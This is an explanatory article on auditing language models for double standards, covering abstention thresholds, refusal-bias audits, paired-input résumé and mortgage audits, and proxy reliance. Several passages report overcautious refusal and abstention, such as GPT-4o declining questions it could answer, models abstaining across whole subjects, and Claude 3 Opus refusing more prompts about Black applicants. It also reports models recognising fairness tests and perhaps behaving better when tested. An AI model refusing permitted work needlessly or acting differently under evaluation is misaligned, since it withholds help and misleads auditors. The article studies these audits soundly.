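In case 1, the model follows the rule in both subjects. An outcome test would suggest that the model requires much more certainty for history, because its history answers are right much more often. In case 2, the model breaks the rule on 50 law questions, but its accuracy is the same in both subjects, so the outcome test does not detect the violation. The robust outcome test is inconclusive in both cases, so it avoids the false alarm in case 1 but misses the violation in case 2.

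Unlike "apply one standard", the promise gives the auditor a fixed number to test against. If every question the model answers is at least 60% likely to be right, its accuracy on any large batch of answers should be at least about 60%. Suppose the 55% questions in case 2 are all about medieval property law. An auditor who tests 1,000 questions on that topic alone would expect accuracy of 55%, give or take three points, which would be good evidence of a violation. But the auditor has to choose the topic without looking at which answers were wrong, because a batch picked for its wrong answers can fall below 60% even if the model kept its promise. Accuracy above 60% on every topic proves little, because easy questions within a topic can hide harder ones that the model should have declined.

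### An outcome test of a health-care score

Researchers have used a form of outcome test on an algorithm, although not on a language model. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial tool that American health systems used to find patients for extra-care programmes. It used the scores and later health records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

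Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia across the range of scores. The programme was a benefit, so Black patients effectively had to be sicker to get it.

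This comparison avoids two problems that affect studies of judges and police. The researchers could see each patient's score, so they could avoid infra-marginality by comparing people right at the cut-off. They also had health records for patients outside the programme, so they didn't have a selective labels problem. The programme might have improved the health of those who joined, but the researchers' checks ruled out a large effect.

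The algorithm didn't use race, and the hospital applied the same cut-offs to everyone. The gap arose because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs, which it did well for both groups. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, and in the top 5% of scores they were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because they faced barriers to getting care and were treated worse when they got it. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

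Whether the hospital had a double standard depends on the relevant outcome. It had one threshold if that outcome is cost but two if it is illness, so an auditor who had only scores and costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Illness is the better choice because the programme was meant to help patients with complex health needs, but no one can tell from the scores which outcome to use.

To see how much the prediction target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new algorithms on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The researchers also simulated closing the health gap at the 97th percentile by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, which raised the Black share of the group from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors'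 judgement did little to correct the original scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

After the study, the researchers offered free help to remove bias from other health-care algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. Later papers have used the case to test new methods. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs matters when the target is biased, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the less biased target.

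### What is easier with a model

Selective labels are much less of a problem with models, at least for questions with known answers, because an auditor can ask a model the same question twice, once with the option to abstain and once without.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts. When it had to answer every question, it got 63.7% right. When it could abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%.

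If GPT-4o's answers were otherwise the same in both rounds, the 33.7-point drop in correct answers (from 63.7 to 30.0) came entirely from declining, and it would have gotten about 60% of the questions it declined right. It therefore gave up many correct answers for a small gain in accuracy. The estimate is rough, because the model's preferred answer sometimes changed between rounds, but nobody could make even a rough estimate for a single judge.

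The first round also gave the researchers a measure of confidence. They took the probability that GPT-4o assigned to its chosen option and rescaled it, using a separate set of 1,000 questions, so that it matched the model's actual accuracy as closely as possible. They then modelled the decision to abstain as

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Difficulty was measured by how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled, and it added little once confidence was in the model. The threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, and for GPT-4o it was about 77%.

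This comes much closer to measuring a threshold than anything an auditor could do with police records, but it requires the probabilities behind the model's words, which some companies don't provide. Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate its own confidence in words. These ratings predicted whether an answer was right less well than the probability-based measure did, but they helped to predict abstention even after accounting for that measure. An auditor who relies on only one measure will therefore miss part of what drives the decision.

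Repeated queries also help an auditor distinguish a difference between groups from random variation. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of how models decide complaints, recommends asking the same question several times, changing the order of the options, and rewording the complaint without changing who seems to have written it. If the answers vary as much across these repeats and changes as between groups, the auditor has little evidence of group bias. The study also recommends checking final decisions as well as scores, because a higher score doesn't always lead to a better remedy.

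### Thresholds that don't stay put

The 77% figure describes a gradual change, not a sharp cut-off. On the fitted curve, GPT-4o answers about 27% of the time at 57% confidence and abstains about 27% of the time at 97% confidence. If the threshold were sharp and the model's confidence accurate, accuracy on answered questions would be at least 77%, but it was 69%. An auditor who assumed a sharp threshold would have wrongly ruled out Kumaran and colleagues' 77% estimate.

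The threshold also depends on the prompt. The prompt in this experiment told the model that it was better to be "safe than sorry" and that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. A less cautious prompt might well have produced a lower threshold.

Kumaran and colleagues then told the models what threshold to use. GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of only about 46%. The same fitted formula implies that an instruction to answer above 60% would work like a threshold of about 88%. With the same prompt, Google's Gemma 3 27B hardly abstained until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a stated threshold of 100%, and the researchers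 used the one with the highest abstention rate.

A developer can also state the stakes and leave the model to work out the threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. If c is the chance of being right, answering is worthwhile when

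c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

A penalty of 1.5 points therefore implies a 60% threshold, and a penalty of 100 implies 99%. But the models abstained about as rarely with large penalties as with small ones. On a very hard set of questions with penalties of at least 10, the ten models in the main results followed the rule implied by their own stated confidence 12% to 62% of the time. Telling them to use their confidence made almost no difference.

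These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Kumaran and colleagues, who gave the models a percentage instead of asking them to derive one from a penalty. The two teams also used different models and questions. Newer models may do better on both tasks. But a threshold measured under one prompt gives an auditor evidence only about that prompt.

Companies also replace their models. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated a fairness audit of investment decisions on newer models from four companies. After correcting for 36 comparisons, it found two clear changes, one in how DeepSeek's models treated female founders and one in how they treated elite founders. These changes show that an old audit may not describe the current model. The other comparisons don't rule out further changes.

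### Could stated probabilities be the beliefs behind a model's choices?

Asking a model for its risk estimate is the simplest way to measure it, but the number it gives may have little to do with how it decides. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed tests for this that need only outputs. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of an illness. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 cases each and five repetitions.

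The first test is called conditional independence. Let p be the stated probability, a the model's choice and θ the truth about whether the patient is ill. If p is the belief that drives the choice, then

Pr(a | p, θ) = Pr(a | p).

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of illness, and 40 of them are ill. In the separate conversation, it diagnoses the illness in 20 of the 40 ill patients but only 6 of the 60 healthy ones. Its diagnoses must depend on something about the patients that the stated 40% leaves out. If the model believed only that each patient had a 40% chance of illness, it would diagnose ill and healthy patients at the same rate, apart from chance.

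The second test is monotonicity. For any two choices a₁ and a₂, the researchers look at

s(p) = Pr(a = a₁ | a is a₁ or a₂, p).

As p rises, s(p) should move in only one direction. For example, as a model's stated probability of an illness rises, the model should not become less likely to diagnose that illness compared with ruling it out. A gradual threshold like GPT-4o's would pass this test.

Neither test requires researchers to know how bad the model considers a missed illness or a false alarm. Both allow for random variation and caution about risk. With three choices, the monotonicity test also assumes that adding or removing one option does not change the relative odds of the other two.

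All four models failed the first test on all four tasks. The table shows how large the failures were, measured by how much better the researchers could predict a model's choices when they knew the true diagnosis as well as the stated probability. The last column counts the comparisons, three per task, in which the monotonicity test found any statistically significant violation.

| Model | Improvement in predicting choices | Comparisons with a monotonicity violation |
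|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0–12% | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3–16% | 2 of 12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | None to 23% | 4 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1–12% | 4 of 12 |

GPT-5 with high reasoning did best overall. The worst monotonicity result was Llama's on diabetes, where half of the comparisons between lower and higher stated probabilities violated monotonicity for the choice between diagnosing the illness and ruling it out. Most of the other violations involved deferring, so they may partly reflect the extra assumption about three choices.

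The first set of failures may occur because a model weighs some details of a case separately from the probability of illness, like the judge who favours parents. Yamin and colleagues checked this by including the patient's recorded details in the prediction. Knowing the true diagnosis still improved the prediction in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and task, though usually by less. Their measures also disagree in places. For Llama on crying children, the failure was the largest on the main statistical test, but knowing the true diagnosis did not clearly improve the prediction.

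These tests can rule out a stated probability as the belief behind a model's choices, but they can't confirm that it is. A model that chose at random and stated random probabilities would pass the first test. Stated probabilities can still be useful, since many of the failures were small. But an auditor who measures thresholds by stated confidence and finds different ones for history and law should check whether the model just reports its confidence differently in the two subjects.

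### Audits of refusals and abstention

Several recent audits examine models' refusals and abstentions, mostly by comparing their rates. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, inserted the names of 41 groups into 800 harmful requests, such as requests for insulting stereotypes. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B refused more often when the requests were about Jews or Muslims than about other religious groups. Among requests about nationalities, those about Mexicans were among the three most refused for every model, while those about Americans, Canadians and French people were among the least refused. GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference by gender, but the other models refused requests about transgender people more often than requests about men or women.

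This is good evidence that the models treated similar requests differently. It doesn't identify a threshold, because a model might estimate that the same insult does more harm when it targets a persecuted group, and a single threshold for harm would then produce different refusal rates. To distinguish this from a double standard, the auditor would need to know how much harm each text would cause. People disagree about that, and nobody has a record of it like a bank's record of repayments.

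Factual questions are easier to mark, but an auditor still has to decide what counts as success. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,000 questions in six fields, including law and health. If the correct figure was 24.8, it classed an answer of 25 as partially correct. The best model varied by field; for example, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and Grok 4 in health.

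They also reported a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right. This rate depends on the mix of questions as well as on how readily the model guesses. In case 1 of the illustration, the model has the same 60% threshold in both subjects, yet its hallucination rate would be about 5% for history and 26% for law.

*HalluHard* (2026) asked about obscure or invented facts in five subjects and found that hallucination did not seem to depend on the subject. This result doesn't establish a common threshold either, for the same reason that equal accuracy doesn't in case 2.

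*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a small model as having a "stricter abstention threshold" for world knowledge after training, because it refused more often. But the training could instead have lowered the model's confidence and left the threshold where it was. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

Other results suggest that a model's high abstention rate may have little to do with its chance of being right. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight recent models abstained on between 0% and 63% of multiple-choice questions that included the correct answer. The researchers then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, so every available answer was wrong. A model that knew the material should have abstained nearly every time, but abstention rose by only about five percentage points on average. Some of the models that abstained often were probably cautious about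 the whole subject rather than about the questions they were likely to get wrong.

None of these audits identifies separate thresholds for different groups or subjects. Kumaran and colleagues estimate only one threshold for each model, across all questions. No one seems to have published an outcome test or threshold test for a double standard in a language model's refusals or abstentions yet.

An auditor could do this by adapting the method of Kumaran and colleagues. The auditor would ask each history and law question with and without the option to abstain, rescale the model's confidence separately in each subject to match its actual accuracy, and compare the confidence at which the model starts to answer in the two subjects. Without separate rescaling, a model that is overconfident only about history could seem to have one threshold when it has two. The auditor would also need many questions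 near the threshold. In case 1, the model's chance of being right about each history question is either 95% or 30%, so even a perfect measure of its confidence would show only that the history threshold lies somewhere between those two figures.

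## Does choosing the inputs solve the problem?

An auditor who needs more cases near the threshold can write them. Researchers who study the police have to work with the drivers officers happened to stop, but anyone who can query a model can choose its inputs. Auditors usually do this with a paired-input audit, in which they submit inputs that are identical except for one attribute, such as the applicant's name, and compare the outputs.

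### From testers to résumés

Social scientists first used this method on people. In one version, a Black tester and a white tester with matched qualifications apply for the same job in person. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) reports results from three American cities. In Washington, only the white tester got the job in 19.1% of 241 pairs, and only the Black tester in 5.8%. The corresponding figures were 9.6% and 4.5% in Chicago, and 4.8% and 8.3% in Denver, where the gap was reversed. Heckman thought these results showed at most a slight preference for white applicants.

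Live testers can also differ in ways that nobody intended. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, reports that testers in one prominent set of studies were told during training how pervasive discrimination was, which might have changed how they behaved in interviews. Written applications avoid this problem. In the best-known study of this kind, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, randomly giving each a white-sounding or Black-sounding name. Employers called back 9.7% of the applicants with white-sounding names, and the rate for those with Black-sounding names was about a third lower.

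For the pairs an auditor tests, matching removes two problems that affect studies of real decisions. One is omitted variables. A researcher with a bank's records may not know which applicants have missed a payment, but an auditor who writes the application knows its whole payment history, which is the same under both names. The other is infra-marginality, which arises because average success rates mix cases with different risks. In a paired audit, both groups submit the same applications, so neither has more safe cases than the other. The auditor doesn't need to know who would have repaid. If a model reliably approves an application under one name and rejects it under another, the name caused the difference, whether or not the model had a good reason to respond to it.

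But each pair shows only how the model treats that particular application. Suppose a model approves white applicants with at least a 50% chance of repaying and Black applicants with at least a 60% chance. The name on the application then changes the decision only when the applicant's chance is between 50% and 60%. Even though the thresholds stay the same, an auditor who writes only excellent applications will find no gap, while one who writes only applications in that range will see the model approve every white applicant and reject every Black one.

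### Heckman and Siegelman's objection

In 1993 Heckman and Peter Siegelman pointed out a worse problem, which is that a paired audit can find a gap when the employer applies the same standard to both groups, and can also miss a double standard.

Their argument starts from an employer who hires anyone whose apparent productivity reaches a level c. Productivity is the sum of X₁, which the researcher has fixed on the résumé, and X₂, which covers everything else. X₂ has the same average in both groups but varies more in one of them. If it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, an applicant's chance of getting the job is

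Φ((X₁ − c)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table uses the variances from Heckman's illustration, 1 for group A and 2.25 for group B, so σ is 1 and 1.5. The last column adds a real double standard by raising c from 0 to 0.25 for group B.

| Quality of the résumé (X₁) | Hiring rate, group A | Hiring rate, group B, same standard | Hiring rate, group B, higher standard |
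|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 25% | 20% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 37% | 31% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 43% |
| +1 | 84% | 75% | 69% |

Unusually high and unusually low values of X₂ are both more common in group B. An applicant with a weak résumé needs an unusually high X₂ to get the job, while an applicant with a strong résumé gets it unless X₂ is unusually low. With a single standard, an audit using weak résumés would therefore report discrimination against group A, and one using strong résumés would report discrimination against group B. The difference in spread would look like a difference in standards, as it did with the red and blue drivers. With the higher standard for group B, group B would still appear favoured in an audit using weak résumés, and an audit using résumés at −0.5 would show no gap.

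Neumark's correction requires résumés of at least two quality levels. Let γ be the amount by which the employer marks group B up or down, and β the value of an improvement in the résumé. Measured in units of group A's spread,

Pr(hired | A) = Φ(βX₁ − c) and Pr(hired | B) = Φ((βX₁ + γ − c)/σ).

At a single quality level, many combinations of γ and σ fit the same two hiring rates. With more levels, the auditor can also see how strongly each group's hiring rate responds to a better résumé. Under the double standard in the table, improving the résumé from −1 to +1 raises group A's rate from 16% to 84% and group B's from 20% to 69%. On the bell curve, these are moves of 2 and 1.33 standard deviations. If the improvement is worth the same to the employer in both groups, group B's spread must be 1.5 times as wide as group A's (2/1.33). Group B's 43% at the middle level is 0.17 standard deviations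 below the halfway point, and multiplying by 1.5 gives the true penalty of 0.25.

Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés happened to vary in quality. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names. Neumark took the weaker response as a sign of a wider spread, and estimated that the standard deviation was 15% to 37% larger for Black applicants. In his main estimates, employers' lower valuation of Black applicants reduced their callback rate by 5 to 9 percentage points, and the wider spread offset part of this. A simple comparison of callback rates gives a gap of about 3 points.

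These estimates are rough. The difference in spread was not statistically significant, and the smallest estimate of the penalty, 5.4 points, had a standard error of 4. The correction gives little reason to think the original study exaggerated discrimination, but we can't use it to determine how much the study understated it.

It also depends on β being the same for both groups. Employers who distrusted Black applicants' credentials would also respond weakly to their better résumés, regardless of the spread. When résumés vary in several ways, researchers can partly check this, because a difference in spread should shrink the effect of every credential by the same proportion. Neumark's data were consistent with that pattern, but employers who discounted all of Black applicants' credentials by the same proportion would also produce it.

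The objection is easier to address with models than with employers. The auditor wrote the whole application, so the model has no information about the applicant that the auditor lacks. The model may still use a name to infer what the application leaves out, as an employer might. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found that racial gaps in the mortgage rates models recommended were generally smaller when the prompt included more financial detail, which fits this explanation. But an auditor can submit thousands of applications at every quality level and report the gap at each level, which would be hard to do with employers.

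### Three audits of language models

An early audit of this kind, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), tested Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from that year. The audit used 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as granting a visa, approving a loan or making a job offer, and varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 prompts. For each prompt, it recorded the probability that the model assigned to "yes". Comparing these probabilities can show a difference between two prompts, such as a drop from 95% to 90%, even when the decision would be the same.

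Claude 2.0 gave "yes" a higher probability for women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and a lower probability for people over 60. When only a name indicated race, the racial effects were much smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Rewriting the questions in other styles changed the size of the effects but not their direction. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal removed most of the effects.

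In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They changed names, pronouns and other details to make eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. Eight language models then rated the candidates from 1 to 5. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates than to white candidates.

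The researchers also asked the models to state each candidate's race and gender, and the answers usually matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time. Without this check, a result of no difference could just mean that the models hadn't inferred race and gender from the names. A later version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that the gaps came from training meant to correct bias, but only as a hypothesis.

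A mortgage audit from the same period found the opposite. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) wrote six versions of each of 1,000 real American loan applications, combining two races with three credit scores, making 6,000 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. A Black applicant would have needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval.

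The gap depended on the quality of the application. For applicants with a credit score of about 654, it was 13.3 points for approvals and 0.47 points for interest rates. Meta's two Llama 3 models approved at least 99% of applications, so an auditor who looked only at approvals would have found little or no gap and cleared them. But like the other six models in the study, they recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants.

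Refusals can hide a gap as well. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every prompt about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant. When it answered, it recommended approval 9.8 percentage points less often for Black applicants. An audit that discarded the refusals without reporting them would miss the difference in how often the model answered.

As with Claude 2.0, the effects were smaller when a name indicated race. In those cases, GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 1.3 points less often and recommended interest rates 0.10 points higher for them. Adding a single sentence, "You should use no bias in making this decision", to the original prompts eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap by about 60%.

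Some models appear on both sides of the conflict between these audits, so the choice of models probably doesn't fully explain it. GPT-3.5 gave higher ratings to teachers from racial minorities in Gaebler and colleagues' audit, but recommended fewer approvals and higher interest rates for Black borrowers in Bowen and colleagues'. It may have responded to race differently for jobs and for loans. The results may also differ because the hiring audit used names and pronouns, while this part of the mortgage audit stated the applicant's race outright, or because the two teams used different versions of GPT-3.5. Comparing the published results can't separate these explanations.

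### Does the format of the question explain the conflict?

Vohra and Ravikiran tested another possible explanation for the disagreement between audits in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026). In a study of charitable aid, Martin Lukk had found that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. If this reversal were general, it could account for much of the disagreement. The age of the models might matter too. Vohra and Ravikiran cite *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), in which Gao, Jiang and Yan compared matched candidates for 6,007 real job postings and found that the direction of bias reversed between older and newer models.

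Their own study covered hiring, consumer lending and medical triage. In each domain they took 12 profiles without names and combined each one with 40 names, five for every combination of four races and two genders. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, along with two models that anyone can download, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. Each model judged the applications in three formats:

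- a rating from 1 to 5
- a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to shortlist the candidate
- a ranking of four applications, with ties allowed.

Some rankings were transparent tests, with the same profile under four names. In others, the researchers disguised the test by using four profiles of different quality, and rotated the races so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and list position. Including replications and extra checks, the study used 40,726 requests.

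The researchers planned 36 comparisons. In each domain and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women's names with men's. Even if names had no effect, about two comparisons would look significant at the usual 5% level, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, none of the 36 was significant. Their main test, which looked for a reversal between rating and ranking Black job candidates, also did not detect one. That result isn't very informative on its own, because the margin of error included a reversal as large as Lukk's.

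### What the study excludes

A finding of no difference is useful only if the audit could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checking whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For planted disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, but their margins of error included zero. The method therefore worked for large disparities but not reliably for ones as small as those in dispute, for which the researchers relied on the precision of their estimates.

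They compared their results with two effects from Lukk's study, an advantage of 0.090 rating points for Black applicants and a penalty of 0.067 ranking positions for Asian applicants.

| Effect | Domain | Evidence | Excluded at the published size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advantage | Hiring | At most 0.084 points | Yes, narrowly |
| Rating advantage | Lending | 0.045 points, with an upper limit of 0.074 | Yes |
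| Rating advantage | Triage | 0.003 points, with an upper limit of 0.021 | Yes |
| Ranking penalty | Hiring | At most 0.052 positions | Yes |
| Ranking penalty | Lending | Could reliably detect only 0.132 positions or more | No |
| Ranking penalty | Triage | Could reliably detect only 0.232 positions or more | No |

The ranking limit for hiring comes from comparing Black and white names, but Lukk had found the penalty for Asian names and no effect for Black ones. The limit therefore rules out a penalty of that size for Black candidates, which isn't quite the published effect. The researchers also obtained the limit by adding 12,000 ranking entries after seeing their first, less precise result, though they disclosed this and kept the extra data out of the 36 planned comparisons.

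Smaller effects remain possible. In both hiring and lending, models rated applications with Black names slightly higher, by about half of Lukk's 0.090 points. Either difference would have been statistically significant if it had been the only one tested, so this is weak evidence of a small advantage. The advantage may also depend on the settings. In hiring, it fell from 0.075 points to 0.009 when two of the models could reason before answering.

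The yes-or-no decisions in hiring give a tighter limit. Models shortlisted candidates with Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than those with white names, with an interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. That is much smaller than the 3-point gap in callbacks in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study. But the figure comes from only 12 profiles. If none of them was close to a model's threshold for shortlisting, the name would not have changed any decision, even if the model applied a double standard.

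Vohra and Ravikiran's results do not overturn the mortgage audit, whose largest gaps appeared when the prompt stated the applicant's race. They used only names, did not ask for interest rates and tested newer models. Their results also do not rule out a reversal when models must rank candidates without ties, as the earlier side-by-side audits required. When they reran Lukk's own aid requests, both effects went in the same direction as in the original, but the margins of error included zero. They conjecture that something about the aid requests may produce the reversal.

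### Effects of the test itself

List position mattered about as much as any demographic difference. In the disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The margin of error for the difference between the two effects included zero, so position may not have mattered more. Still, an auditor who always listed the white candidate first could easily mistake an effect of position for one of race.

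The order of the options can matter far more in other systems. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested twelve models on questions about stereotypes, including several built to pick from a fixed list of options instead of writing text. Swapping two of the options changed from 0% to 73% of a model's choices. They recommend that auditors always test more than one order.

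Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models, in a separate session, what each request had been for. The models identified every transparent test as a test of fairness when they chose from a list of possible purposes, and did so 89% of the time when they answered in their own words. But they gave the same answers when the four applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so they may have been reacting to the otherwise identical text. They identified 70% of the disguised tests as tests of fairness when given the list, but mentioned fairness or bias in only 2% of their own descriptions, so the list seems to have suggested the answer.

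Recognition matters because a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. In this study's transparent rankings, the models tied all four candidates every time, as they did when only the hobby or neighbourhood differed. A tie is a sensible answer for identical applications, but it doesn't show whether the model would prefer one group in a close contest between different people.

Matching is meant to prevent omitted-variable bias, but a mistake in assigning the inputs can bring it back. When the researchers tested one rewording of the rating instruction, a scheduling mistake assigned Black names to weaker applications. Under the original instruction, these applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. As a result, the new wording seemed to lower the ratings of Black candidates by 0.32 points, but its effect on the same applications was 0.01 points.

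### Which system did the audit reach?

An auditor who controls the inputs may still test a different system from the one in use. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no racial or sex difference that remained after correction in four models, and traced the one apparent pattern to a single name. It recommends using several names for each group and auditing every configuration in use separately, since the same model can run with different instructions and settings.

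An auditor might, for example, want to measure how often chatbots get facts about voting wrong or recommend candidates, both of which McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

Voters type their questions into a public chatbot, but an auditor with thousands of questions may find it easier to send them through a developer interface, which companies use to build their own products. That interface may not use the same instructions, search tools and filters as the chatbot, in which case the auditor is measuring a system that ordinary voters don't use.

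The auditor can check for this by sending the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and publishing both error rates. The timing matters because companies keep changing their products.

Vohra and Ravikiran made a similar comparison by having models submit shortlisting decisions either as text or through a software command. The gap was 0.2 percentage points against Black candidates with text and 1.5 points in their favour with the command. Neither gap was distinguishable from zero, and changing the interface made no detectable difference. The margin of error with the command was nearly 3 points either way, so that result rules out a 3-point gap against Black candidates, like the one in Bertrand and Mullainathan's callbacks, but not a 3-point gap favouring Black candidates.

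## When is reliance on a group-linked input a violation?

Suppose an auditor changes only the neighbourhood and job in a patient's description, and a model then gives priority to a different patient. The change proves that the model uses those details, but not that using them is wrong, because people who live in some areas or do dusty jobs may be sicker. An input like this is a proxy if it correlates with a protected attribute, such as race, that the model isn't given. The auditor can't tell from a changed answer whether the model relies on the proxy too much, too little or about as much as it should.

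To judge whether reliance on a group-linked input is a violation, an auditor needs to know how well the input predicts the outcome. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, solved this problem by using fictional patients.

### An audit with a known answer

Each simulated patient belongs to one of two hidden groups. In the main version, eight numeric fields with clinical names always affect the patient's true risk, and four proxy fields have values that shift with the group. Wu and Xiao control how much of the variation in risk comes from the proxies, from none to about a third. The model sees 80 example patients with risk scores, then chooses which of two new patients should have priority.

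Wu and Xiao used 99 pairs of patients. In each pair, they gave the higher-risk patient, called the target, the proxy values that this patient would have in group 1 and then those for group 0. Everything else stayed the same, and the model saw each version with the patients in both orders. Their measure of reliance, in percentage points, is

reliance = 100 × [Pr(picks target | group 1 values) − Pr(picks target | group 0 values)].

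If a model picks the target 70% of the time with group 1 values and 50% of the time with group 0 values, its reliance is 20 percentage points.

They compared this figure with two references, calculated from the same swaps. The first always picks the patient with the higher true risk, so its reliance is zero when the proxies predict nothing. The second is a Bayesian linear regression, which estimates each field's weight from the same 80 examples given to the model, so it shows how much reliance those examples support. The regression is a demanding standard because it correctly assumes that risk is a weighted sum of the fields and uses the true noise level of the scores.

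### Reliance that doesn't follow the evidence

When the proxies predicted nothing, average reliance was zero for the regression, but 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 25 for Qwen3.7-max and 29 for GPT-5.6 Terra. These models would have favoured one group over the other even without being given anyone's group membership.

Wu and Xiao then made the proxies more predictive in steps, until the regression's reliance on them reached 23 points. At that level, DeepSeek's reliance was 21 points. An auditor who measured only DeepSeek's reliance would see little difference between this result and the earlier 24 points, even though the earlier reliance was almost entirely excess and the later reliance was close to what the evidence supported.

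The second figure was probably close only by coincidence, because the models hardly adjusted to the evidence. Wu and Xiao fitted a line relating each model's reliance to the regression's. A slope of 1 would mean that the model adjusted as much as the regression did, and a slope of 0 would mean that it didn't adjust at all. The average slope for Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05, with a 90% interval from −0.04 to 0.13. When the evidence supported ten more points of reliance, these models added about half a point. A repeated measurement of GPT-5.6 Terra gave a slope of 0.28, still far from 1.

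DeepSeek's 24-point figure is less certain than the other models' figures. DeepSeek often changed its answer when the two patients swapped places, and its reliance was only 2.7 points among the pairs where it didn't. Those may be the pairs where the clinical fields give the clearest answer, so the lower figure doesn't invalidate the result, but it suggests that much of the effect comes from cases where DeepSeek was unsure.

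Part of the excess comes from how the fields are labelled. Wu and Xiao divided each proxy into four bands and labelled them either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both sets of labels carried the same information, and the proxies predicted nothing under either.

| Model | Reliance, ordered levels | Reliance, arbitrary codes | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
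| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
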